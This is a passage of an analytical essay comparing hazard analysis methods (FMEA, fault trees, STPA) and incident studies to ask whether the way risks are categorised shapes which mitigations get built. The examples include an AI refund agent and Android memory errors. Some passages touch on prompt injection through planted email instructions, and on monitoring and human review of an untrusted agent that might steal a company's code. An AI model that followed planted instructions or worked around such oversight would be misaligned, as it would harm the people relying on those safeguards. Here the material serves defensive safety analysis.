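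Saeri and colleagues tried grouping the measures by the risk each one addresses, but settled on a mixture of when in a system's life a measure applies and whether it acts on technology or on people, because this accommodated the most measures. This is slight evidence against a close tie between risk categories and measures. An incident plan or an audit, for example, can serve almost any risk. But they also point out that an organization worried about misinformation would probably need different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities, so the tie may be closer for specific technical measures than for general management.

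The group has begun to connect its data. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool that shows the listed risks, incidents and governance documents for each domain side by side. In April 2026 Michaels was still exploring how to map risks to mitigations systematically. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's guide to its website now includes mitigations among the data the tool connects, but testing whether the choice of headings affects mitigations would require a record of the risk each measure was meant to address. Even with that record, the catalogue would show only which measures the documents recommended, not which they would have recommended under other headings or which were built.

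*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines what people did after incidents. It uses 9,705 entries from three incident collections, including the AI Incident Database. A language model extracted the responses reported in one news article for each entry and found a response in 6,902 of them. The paper sorts nearly all of these using Saeri and colleagues' categories plus some new ones, such as legal action and denial.

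Courts, police or regulators took action in 34% to 45% of the sorted entries, depending on the collection. Somebody restricted or withdrew an AI system in about 20% to 25%, and a company denied responsibility or refused to act in 3% to 4%. Saeri and colleagues' taxonomy, which comes mostly from advice to developers, has no separate category for courts and regulators. In the Arkansas case, only a lawsuit exposed the error, and a list of measures for developers alone would have left lawsuits out.

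The percentages overstate the share of legal responses, since lawsuits make news and engineers usually fix models in private. They also miss many later repairs because they rely on a single article per incident, often the first one published. Even people found the responses hard to sort. Two annotators labelled the same 300 entries and agreed on only 66% of the labels that either of them chose.

Researchers could combine these responses with Mylius's labels for the same incidents to see whether the responses depended more on cause or on domain. A strong link to causes would suggest that a cause-centred framework matches how organizations already respond. It wouldn't show that the framework influenced them, because they acted before anyone had labelled the incidents.

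## Hazard analysis methods compared on the same system

Safety engineers have analysed the same system with several methods and compared the results, which tests the effect of structure more directly than incident records can. Three common methods start at different points on the path from cause to harm. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start from a system's parts or steps and ask how each could fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from one unwanted event and work back to its causes. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the losses they want to prevent. If the starting point affects mitigation, analysts who use different methods should produce different safety requirements.

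### One refund agent, three analyses

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and tells a payment service to issue refunds. A separate program checks each refund against the shop's order record before the payment service issues it.

An analyst doing an FMEA lists the agent's steps, then writes down how each could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. She scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. She multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

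| Step | Failure and effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | The agent opens another customer's order and pays the wrong person | 7 | 2 | 6 | 84 |
| Work out the amount | The agent reads €19.90 as €199 and pays too much | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Send the payment | The payment service's confirmation gets lost, so the agent pays twice | 5 | 5 | 6 | 150 |

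The double payment ranks highest, so her first requirement is that the payment service refuse a second refund for the same item.

The ranking helps a company with a limited budget, but multiplying the scores can give a disaster a low rank. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports an FMEA of a car's collision avoidance system that multiplied three scores from 1 to 5, for a maximum priority of 125. A hacker posing as one of the car's sensors got the top severity score but a priority of only 15, because the attack seemed very unlikely. The highest-ranked software faults scored 80.

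For a fault tree, the analyst starts with the event "the shop pays a refund the customer has no right to". The agent has to approve the refund and the check has to let it through. The agent might approve it because the order record is wrong (R), because the email contains a planted instruction (P) or because the agent misreads the return policy (M). The check might let it through because the order record is wrong (R) or because the check is down (D). The event therefore happens when

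(R or P or M) and (R or D),

which simplifies to R, or P and D, or M and D. Engineers call these three the minimal cut sets, meaning the smallest combinations of faults that produce the event.

Suppose bad records (R) affect 0.1% of requests, planted instructions (P) 0.5% and misread policies (M) 1%, and the check is down 2% of the time. If the faults are independent, 10,000 requests lead to about 10 wrong refunds from bad records, 1 from planted instructions and 2 from misread policies. Bad records are the rarest problem but cause the most wrong refunds, because the agent and the check both rely on them. The analyst therefore requires the check to use a different source, such as the warehouse's own list of returned parcels. However, she can find such joint failures only among the causes she has drawn, and the 1978 experiment with the car that wouldn't start showed that people are poor at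 noticing missing branches.

With STPA, the analyst first lists the losses: the shop loses money, or customers don't get money the shop owes them. She then names the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Next she draws who controls what. A manager sets the return policy for the agent, the agent instructs the payment service, and the payment service reports back. For each instruction, she looks for four ways it could be unsafe. For "issue a refund", they might be:

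- **Missing:** the customer has returned the item, but the agent refuses to pay.
- **Wrong:** the agent pays for an item that the policy excludes.
- **Badly timed:** the agent pays before the parcel has arrived.
- **Too short or too long:** the agent refunds one of three returned items and closes the case.

Finally, she works out how each of these could happen. The agent might pay for an excluded item because the manager shortened the return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updated the agent's instructions. The agent, the check and the payment service would all have worked as designed. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, explains in the *STPA Handbook* that the method is meant to catch such cases. To prevent this one, she requires that a new return policy not take effect until the agent has it.

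An STPA analyst can also turn each hazard into a rule for preventing it and a rule for responding to it. In a STAMP Workshop (2026) exercise, a software service had to deliver accurate data and, if it didn't, notify the customer and the incident team. The refund agent could have similar rules, one to prevent wrong refunds and one to make sure the finance department is told about any that occur.

| | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA |
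|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's first question | How could this step fail? | What could combine to cause this event? | What do we not want to lose? |
| Direction | From cause to harm | From unwanted event to cause | From harm to cause |
| Requirement | Refuse a second refund for the same item | Give the check its own source of information | Update the agent before a new policy takes effect |

A careful analyst could reach all three requirements with any of the methods. In an FMEA, she could list "read the return policy" as a step and "the policy is out of date" as a failure. In STPA, she would treat the lost confirmation as missing feedback, which would lead her to the double payment. But each method makes different problems easy to notice, and we can only learn how much that matters in practice by comparing them.

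### Comparisons on trains, cars and boats

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) report the best controlled comparison of the three methods in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven, which analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time. For each method, the group had two hours of training and then two hours to agree on one list of safety requirements.

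| Average over the three systems | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA was statistically significantly more effective than both fault trees (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021). FMEA was more effective than fault trees, but that difference was only just significant (p = 0.044). STPA also took significantly longer than the other two. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

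STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks when time is taken into account. The STPA groups reported about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% longer, so they reported only about 10% more per hour. Extra time explains less of STPA's lead over fault trees, which is still about 45% per hour. However, the methods themselves may have caused the differences in time. The FMEA groups stopped with nearly half an hour left, probably because they had filled in their tables, while STPA gave its groups more questions to work through.

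The figures also rest on only nine group reports, one for each combination of method and system. The shares in the first row add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted duplicates separately. The row therefore can't show how many requirements a team would have missed by choosing the wrong method. The researchers took their types of requirement partly from a book by Leveson, which may have favoured her method. They also counted requirements without judging how useful each one was.

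Sulaman and colleagues got much closer hazard counts from the two methods on the collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. One researcher had already found 22 hazards with STPA. Another, who hadn't seen those results, found 21 with FMEA. The two methods took roughly the same time.

The researchers report that 13 hazards were common to both lists and 9 were unique to STPA. But their own matching pairs 11 STPA hazards with 13 FMEA hazards, because two STPA entries each cover two FMEA entries. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA produced and 8 that only FMEA produced. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for each type, and a hazard can belong to more than one type.

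| Type of hazard | Both methods | STPA only | FMEA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of hazards | 11 | 11 | 8 |

Each method missed much of what the other found, but both found similar types of hazard. They differed on interaction hazards, as STPA's supporters would expect, but only by two. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry and the STPA analyst had five in research, and two people using the same method might have disagreed just as much.

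STPA produced more detailed causes. For many of its hazards, the analyst listed late, missing or corrupted signals as well as broken sensors. This could matter for mitigation, since a spare sensor doesn't help if the signal arrives too late. But Sulaman and colleagues didn't compare countermeasures, and they describe the countermeasure step as exactly the same in both methods.

Norwegian researchers have made two further comparisons. In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, in which analysts ask how each of a system's functions could go wrong. They concluded that STPA was better suited to systems with several interacting, software-heavy parts. This fits the Stuttgart result, although this study did not compare STPA with FMEA or fault trees.

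The other comparison used a three-metre model of an autonomous boat. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018) tried versions of FMEA and STPA that also cover deliberate attacks, and a third method based on how people use and misuse a system. With FMEA they mostly found single failures, such as a lost connection. With STPA they found more problems between actors, such as an operator setting a launch position while the dock is busy with other ships. With the third method they found errors in the order of operations, such as giving commands before completing the safety procedures.

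These differences match the starting points well, but the analyses also differed in scope. Torkildson and colleagues limited the FMEA to the boat's onboard computer, while their STPA included human operators. The STPA also took far more work. Drawing its control diagram alone took 30 hours, compared with 18 for the first three activities of the FMEA.

Many of the more enthusiastic results come from people with a stake in STPA. Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA made the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In one of these, Fleming and colleagues found 19 safety requirements for an air traffic procedure that were missing from two official analyses. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, calls STPA "powerful" and says fault trees and similar techniques overlook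 causes such as flawed requirements. Thomas may well be right, but someone who has spent years on a method will probably apply it more skillfully and patiently than other methods.

### Image generators and research agents

The closest comparison for AI is *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image software. The researchers first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such systems. They then applied both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and using the product to plan a film. The lead author carried out all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each.

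| Stage | Failures listed with FMEA | Unsafe actions listed with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The two methods produced much of the same content. With both, the analyst noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalized groups, so the finished product might serve artists from those groups badly.

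The main additional problems STPA identified were communication failures between teams. The team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might tell the product team too late which data to filter. The product team might also never see the results from the filters on finished images, and so configure the model badly. These problems call for a deadline and a reporting line, whereas a filter that lets too much through calls for a better filter or a different threshold.

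The time and the totals were about equal, so thoroughness is a poor explanation for this difference. The difference still depended on what the analyst put into each analysis at the start. She took the steps for the FMEA of training data from a published description of the filtering process, which didn't include handing over requirements, whereas for STPA she drew the two teams as controllers. If she had listed "agree on the requirements" as an FMEA step, "too late" would have been an obvious way for it to fail. Rismani and colleagues also present the lists as illustrations, not complete analyses, so the similar totals may be partly a coincidence.

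Simon Mylius, who labelled the incidents in the AI Incident Database by cause and domain, has tried STPA on a more advanced system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started from an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It concerns an AI company whose researchers use an agent they can't fully trust, and the loss to prevent is the theft of the company's code. The sketch relies on safeguards such as monitoring and human review. Mylius looked at four ways in which people or software could operate those safeguards unsafely, and found several kinds of cause that the argument would need to address:

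| Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Human | The company assumes that its reviewer's judgement can't be swayed |
| Organizational | Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown |
| Operational | Pressure to finish research conflicts with security rules |
| Technical | A safeguard contains a software bug |
| Feedback | Nobody confirms that the safeguard worked |

An engineer who considered only the bug would fix the code, but seeing the organizational cause might lead them to give the security team the power to stop the work. The added causes could therefore lead to quite different mitigations. But Mylius acknowledges that the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so it isn't surprising that a closer look found more causes. He also concedes that other systematic methods might find similar ones.

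Before the 2026 break-ins, an STPA analyst could have asked how Anthropic's testers knew the model was offline, and an FMEA analyst could have asked how the block on internet access might fail. Both questions lead to the check that Anthropic later added before each test.

Mylius was also comparing a systematic method with less systematic ones. In 2025, the AI companies' published frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no structured way of finding hazards. Going through a system item by item will probably reveal hazards that a workshop misses, whatever the items are. That is a good reason for a company to adopt a systematic method, but it isn't evidence that starting from losses works better than starting from failures.

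Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Sulaman and colleagues, and Rismani and colleagues did not measure how much two lists differ when separate teams apply the same method to the same system, so their results cannot isolate the effect of structure. The results still suggest that structure affects what people notice. On the car, the boat and the image generator, analysts using STPA more often found problems between components, people or teams, which is where STPA's control diagram directs attention. The evidence that STPA finds more problems overall is weaker, because its lead shrank or vanished when the time spent was similar.

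### From a requirement to a working safeguard

Some engineers connect the choice of method to the kind of measure that follows. In *Development of functional safety requirements for DP driven servicing of wind turbines*, Puisa et al. (2019) studied ships that use computer-controlled thrusters to hold their position while technicians transfer to a turbine. These ships must have an FMEA. Puisa et al. say it helps designers add backup equipment, which limits the consequences of a failure, but does little to help them prevent one, especially in software. They therefore used STPA to write preventive requirements. They give this as their reason for choosing STPA, but they did not test what shipbuilders installed under each method.

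*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) similarly proposes using STPA to anticipate harms from AI products and then design controls for the whole application instead of the model alone. Language models would help developers do the analysis. It is a position paper with a worked example, so it shows that developers can derive controls from hazards this way, but not that companies do.

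Even a precise requirement leaves the choice of mitigation open. Suppose the shop requires that the agent not issue a refund before the warehouse has scanned the parcel. Developers could train the agent to wait, add a filter that blocks early refunds, or have the payment service reject any refund without a scan. The last option is the most reliable because it works even if the agent misbehaves. But if another company runs the payment service and won't change it, the shop may have to settle for the filter. The safeguards built from two analyses could therefore match or differ, whether or not the analysts wrote the same requirement.

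Interviews suggest that the choice of mitigation depends on the practitioner's profession. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) spoke to 30 practitioners at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Engineers tended to favour filters, blocklists, new training data and adjustments to the model, while ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred changes to the user interface, policies, explanations and education.

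One product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. If that is generally true, a company could easily mistake the effect of professional training for the effect of a framework. Teams that start from harms might choose policies, and teams that start from failures might choose filters, because their members come from different professions. A fair comparison would have to test both starting points with people from the same profession.

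The interviewers also gave each practitioner a five-minute introduction to FMEA and to STPA, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples. The practitioners liked the structure of both. Some found FMEA too detached from the social setting where people use a product, and several valued STPA for starting with the people affected and what they could lose. But they expected STPA to need more training and cooperation between teams, and wanted evidence that it worked before adopting it. These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of whether companies would try the methods than of how well the methods work.

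Mylius cites a pilot at Google as evidence that STPA can require only modest effort. Two engineers working part-time for five months used it to study the reliability of a service and found defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Preventing incidents is closer to a practical benefit than a count of hazards, but this judgement was made in hindsight, and nobody ran an FMEA alongside for comparison.

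Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The practitioners interviewed said some of their recommendations would take months or years to carry out, and that product teams mostly cared about launching on time. Which mitigations went ahead depended on the available resources and the product team's priorities.

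## From causes found to fixes made: investigators, AI developers and software security

After finding a cause, a team still has to choose a measure, get approval and money for it, and put it in place. Accident investigators have been doing this for much longer than AI companies. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied these investigators and published two papers whose titles seem to contradict each other.

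*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Every such manual relies on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes a model from the 1930s as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person who had the accident. An investigator who uses this model will probably find that someone made a mistake, and may well recommend retraining. The 2009 paper concluded that the causes investigators find reflect their model's assumptions, and that those causes typically become the specific problems to fix. If this is right, the choice of model influences which fixes are made as well as which causes are found.

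The study could not test this by comparison, because all eight manuals used the same broad type of model, which the researchers call "complex linear". This roughly means that several causes combine, step by step, to produce an accident. The manuals also show only what investigators are supposed to do.

For the second paper, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), the researchers interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), in *Olycksutredning och sedan*, a later report from the same project, list their fields. Six worked in health care, four on road accidents, and three each in rail, shipping, nuclear power and the national work environment authority. According to Hutchinson, in a summary of the same title, the investigators believed that they fixed what they found, but their own accounts included many other influences on what they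 recommended:

| Influence | What happens |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Investigators can act only on causes they understand |
| Time and money | They can't afford to examine everything |
| Access | They struggle to interview people outside their own company |
| Management | Managers dislike criticism, so their part in the accident is harder to examine |
| Stopping rules | Some stop three steps back from the accident, others once they have about five fixes |
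| Known remedies | They choose problems that they already know how to solve |
| Existing plans | The report supports a fix the organization was already considering |
| Authority | Someone else decides, or the best fix is outside their organization |
| Cost | They recommend a cheaper remedy while waiting for a better one |

Many of the investigators stopped their analysis at "preventable causes", the level at which they could find a practical remedy. The available remedies therefore determined which causes ended up in their reports, which reverses the order that the first paper describes. Someone who compared a report's causes with its recommendations would find a close match and might wrongly conclude that the causes had led to the recommendations. The match between Google DeepMind's risk areas and its mitigations is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

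The researchers doubt that better investigation methods would remove most of these influences, and none of the 22 investigators named a poor method as a constraint. But an investigator who has always used one method is unlikely to notice what it leaves out. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022) attribute such blind spots to both pressure at work and gaps in the methods in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*.

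The two papers are compatible if the accident model affects which causes investigators notice, and practical limits affect which of those causes anyone fixes. Lundberg and colleagues found that the manuals gave strong guidance on analysing accidents and writing reports, but weaker and more varied guidance on designing, introducing and following up measures. That leaves much of the choice of fixes open to practical limits.

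### Recommendations in a Swedish hospital

Recommendations are often hard to trace back to a cause. Most of the accident reports in *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* do not explicitly link their recommendations to their findings. In *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014) studied whether recommendations led to action. They collected 55 investigations from a Swedish university hospital and asked the responsible managers what had happened to 254 of the recommendations.

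| Who would have to act | Action taken | No action | Not known | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The department alone | 82 | 53 | 40 | 47% |
| The department and others in the hospital | 30 | 26 | 16 | 42% |
| Someone outside the hospital | 1 | 6 | 0 | 14% |

Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that a recommendation is more likely to lead to action if it is "close in space", meaning the department can carry it out by itself. Their figures support this only weakly. The first two rates differ by five percentage points, and the third is based on only seven recommendations.

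Most of the narrowing happened earlier, when the investigators wrote their reports and made 69% of their recommendations for the department alone. The researchers blame the hospital's investigation method, which treats an accident as a chain of events and so leads investigators to causes near the patient. They may be right, but every investigation used that method, so there is no other method to compare it with. Investigators may also have avoided recommending things that the manager who commissioned the report couldn't do. Lack of time is a less likely explanation, because the investigations took from 12 to 150 working hours and the longer ones led to much the same pattern of action.

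Staff turnover also mattered. The hospital's new chief medical officer had looked at only 3 of the 29 investigations that holders of the post had commissioned or overseen. Nobody kept a proper record of which recommendations the hospital had carried out. In 19 of 50 cases, the accident also led directly to changes that no report had recommended, such as a small recurring training course that staff in one department started themselves.

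Three public bodies investigated one death at a Swedish hospital, which makes the case close to a natural experiment. In October 2010, a patient recovering from heart surgery was moved to another intensive care unit because beds were short, and died there during the night. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) compared the reports in *One event, three investigations*. The hospital took 4 months and wrote 14 pages, while the national accident investigation authority took 33 months and wrote 81. Each named four causes, all from about the last six hours, and the two lists were nearly identical. They included staff's limited understanding of the heart monitors and a poor handover between nurses. The health regulator, which mainly reviewed the hospital's work, added no causes.

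Neither list included why Swedish hospitals run short of intensive care beds. The accident authority had far more time than the hospital, so a lack of resources is a poor explanation for this omission. Wrigstad and colleagues point to the three bodies' shared assumption that accidents happen when staff depart from a safe routine. However, the bodies did not work independently. The hospital's investigation is normally a main source for the authorities and may have shaped what they looked for.

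The hospital and the accident authority agreed on the causes but recommended different measures. The hospital wanted changes to working procedures and staff behaviour. The accident authority wanted the regulator to make sure that the hospital had a safety management system and followed it. By law, the authority can address recommendations only to regulators, so its legal powers explain the difference better than its diagnosis does.

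### What IBM's developers could afford to fix

Lee and colleagues' interviews with 35 IBM developers show similar pressures in companies that build AI agents. Each developer chose three of eight principles, such as privacy or accountability, and rated the risks listed under them. For the ranking before the bow-tie exercise, the researchers picked five of the risks that the developer considered relevant.

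The left half of this table gives the main considerations behind the rankings, and the right half gives the obstacles to reducing risks:

| Consideration | Developers | Obstacle | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 | Engineering cost | 22 |
| Confidence in the existing system | 14 | Risk seen as someone else's responsibility | 15 |
| Adoption by users | 13 | Worse performance by the agent | 12 |
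| Failures after launch | 12 | Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Regulation | 11 | Lack of time | 9 |
| Clients and business goals | 9 | Running costs | 6 |
| Difficulty of the fix | 9 | Other teams with different priorities | 6 |

Besides cleaning data, restricting access and asking people to approve actions, 14 developers added checks that the agent had done its task correctly, often using a second model. Another 14 relied on ordinary software practices such as backups, testing and code review, and 13 let users see the agent's steps or sources. The most common way to restrict the agent itself, used by 15 developers, was to make it less adaptable, for example by fixing its workflow or the form of its answers. Others gave the agent fewer tools or easier problems.

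Many of these controls made the agents less valuable. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, because the agent could handle more kinds of request. But its results were harder to repeat, and the team now runs it as a "predefined workflow". Another developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Choosing such a control is therefore a commercial decision as well as a safety decision, which helps explain why a team might settle for a disclaimer. One developer who had used a disclaimer called it "a crappy solution".

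All this supports the view that business needs and available tools determine which mitigations companies build. In one case, an agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security flaw. The agent's developers knew what the problem was, but the other team had different priorities, so the developers had to find a workaround. Reclassifying the flaw as a harm, a hazard or a cause would not have given them control of the other team's code.

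The study can't rule out that the AI Risk Atlas's headings influenced how developers ranked the risks, because all 35 worked for one company and used that same catalogue. If the headings influenced everyone in the same way, comparing their answers would not reveal it. Even developers who answered sincerely would probably not have mentioned the headings, since people tend to explain a choice by what differed between the options and not by what stayed the same.

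The ranking exercise itself could have steered developers. The catalogue listed job losses under the principle of human, social and environmental wellbeing, so developers who hadn't chosen that principle were not given job losses to rank. But developers also worried about things the catalogue did not fully cover. These made up three of the ten main concerns the researchers identified in the interviews: agents that break their own rules, errors that build up over several steps, and delays that build up over several steps. Developers could have learned about all three by running their products.

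The bow-tie diagram is unlikely to have influenced the controls, because the researchers asked about controls that the teams had already applied. At most, the diagram affected which controls the developers remembered. The researchers also interviewed only people with experience reducing risks in agent products, at a company with an AI ethics board. Developers with less experience might depend more on whatever list they are given.

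### Android's memory errors

Neither the hospital study nor the IBM study measured whether the fixes worked. Google does have figures on this for Android, its phone operating system, where sorting security flaws by cause accompanied a large change in how engineers write code.

The cause was memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. One flaw in Android's Bluetooth software let attackers run their own code on a phone by sending a PIN that was too long for the space reserved for it. In the programming languages C and C++, programmers are largely responsible for preventing such errors. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent most of them automatically.

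The cause of many software vulnerabilities had been known for years. According to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), memory errors had accounted for more than 65% of vulnerabilities across the industry for over a decade. Companies first patched flaws as they were found, then made flaws harder to exploit, and later searched for them with automated tests (Google, 2024). None of these three approaches stopped programmers from making the same errors. Around 2019, the Android team began to prioritize memory-safe languages for new code because managing memory errors was becoming more costly and complex.

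The results below come from Google's own figures. The last column is an estimate, made by dividing each count by its share and subtracting the memory errors.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of vulnerabilities | Memory errors | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 | about 70 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 | about 150 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected) | about 115 |
| 2025 | Below 20% | – | – |

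The number of memory errors fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024, despite a small rise in 2023, when Google received unusually many reports. Their share of all flaws is a less reliable measure of progress because it also falls when other flaws become more common. If the number of other flaws had stayed at 70, the share in 2022 would have been 55% instead of 36%.

The total can also change quickly. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), compared with about 20 a month in the years up to 2022. If even 20% of those were memory errors, that would be 40 in one month, more than Google projected for the whole of 2024. The two totals may not cover the same software, so this is a reason to watch the counts, not evidence that the policy has failed.

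Google did not have to rewrite its old code to reduce memory errors. Once programmers stop adding new ones, the number tends to fall as people find and fix those that remain. If a vulnerability survives for an average of λ years, the density of vulnerabilities after t years is roughly e^(−t/λ) of its initial value. With Google's average of 2.5 years, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14%, of the density of new code.

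### Was it the diagnosis or the language?

Rust can't explain most of the early drop in Android's memory errors, though it gets much of the credit for the improvement. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) shows that Google's own programmers added very little Rust to the platform between 2020 and 2022. Yet the yearly number of memory errors fell by 138 between 2019 and 2022, and by only 49 in the next two years. Java and Kotlin may explain part of the early drop, since most of the new code in the 2022 version of Android was in memory-safe languages.

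Better testing and protection are another possible explanation. Google introduced several new tools for C and C++ during the same period and expanded its automated tests. Google argues that these can't account for the whole change, because other projects used similar tools without a comparable shift in the kinds of flaw they had. But it concedes that correlation doesn't prove causation.

The later evidence for Rust is stronger. By November 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and its developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, which they fixed before release. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find flaws in it, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

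It is harder to say whether sorting flaws by cause led Google to change languages. Grouping memory errors together made it obvious that a single change could prevent most of the vulnerabilities, but others had the same information. Microsoft attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, according to *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025), and *Software Security Analysis in 2030 and Beyond* (2024) gives the same share for Google's own Chrome browser. In 2024 Google still described 70% as the industry norm, so knowing the cause was evidently not enough to bring the share down.

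A suitable language was probably just as important. Rust can replace C and C++ in the parts of an operating system that need close control of the hardware, where Java and Kotlin aren't simple replacements. Google announced support for Rust in Android 12, the version before the one it described in 2022. It also had a business reason to switch, because memory errors were expensive to manage. Google later found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that its engineers had to reverse medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Google couldn't have known this about Android in 2019, so these findings don't explain the original decision, but they gave teams a good reason to keep using Rust.

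The closest parallel in AI is prompt injection. Developers can give it its own category and count every case, but they have no equivalent of Rust that would prevent it in all new products. Seventeen of the IBM developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, partly because many of the controls also ran on language models. They are in roughly the same position as Android's engineers before 2019, who knew the cause of their problem but could mostly only patch, contain or search for it.

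### The same flaws sorted by effect

*An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (Linares-Vásquez, Bavota and Escobar-Velásquez, 2017) covers 660 flaws reported up to November 2016 and records their causes and effects. The effects were loss of confidentiality (an attacker can read data), loss of integrity (an attacker can change data) and loss of availability (the phone or part of it stops working).

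Sorting by effect did little to separate the flaws. Of the 238 that were easiest to exploit, 130 could cause a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If Google had assigned data theft, tampering and outages to separate teams, all three would have been responsible for many of the same flaws. Each team could have made a good case for faster patches or for isolating programs from one another, which limit the damage whatever the cause. A new programming language would have been harder to justify, because a list of effects doesn't show how many of the flaws share a cause.

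Effects are still a better guide to urgency than causes. The worst flaw in the November 2026 updates let an attacker run code on a phone remotely, without any action by the user, so people needed the patch immediately, whatever the flaw's cause. Arghire places the flaw in Android's Framework, a layer that Linares-Vásquez and colleagues describe as written in Java. Rewriting C++ code in Rust might therefore not have prevented it.

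Google also used effects to decide which cause to prioritize. In 2022, memory errors made up only 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones, so a count of causes alone would have understated their importance. A flaw in a permission check usually exposes one kind of information, whereas a memory error can give an attacker everything the affected program can reach.

How broadly each category is defined also matters. Linares-Vásquez and colleagues could identify the type of 510 flaws. Memory errors were the largest group, but accounted for only 103 flaws, or 20%. Google's figure for 2019 was 76%. The earlier study covered older flaws and many in other companies' software, which may explain part of the difference, but it also used narrower categories. For example, some memory errors begin with a mistake in arithmetic, and an analyst could reasonably put them under data handling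 instead. An engineer who saw memory errors at 20%, data handling at 15% and permissions at 11% would have had much less reason to propose a new language than one who saw a single cause at 76%. The choice of categories could therefore have changed the decision, even though both lists sort flaws by cause.

Developers still need the older protections after they remove a cause. In 2025 Google nearly released its first memory vulnerability in Rust, in a section marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the language normally forbids. Vander Stoep reports that attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Scudo, a memory manager that places guard areas around some blocks of memory. Scudo is Android's default, but some manufacturers don't use it, and Google is trying to make it mandatory.
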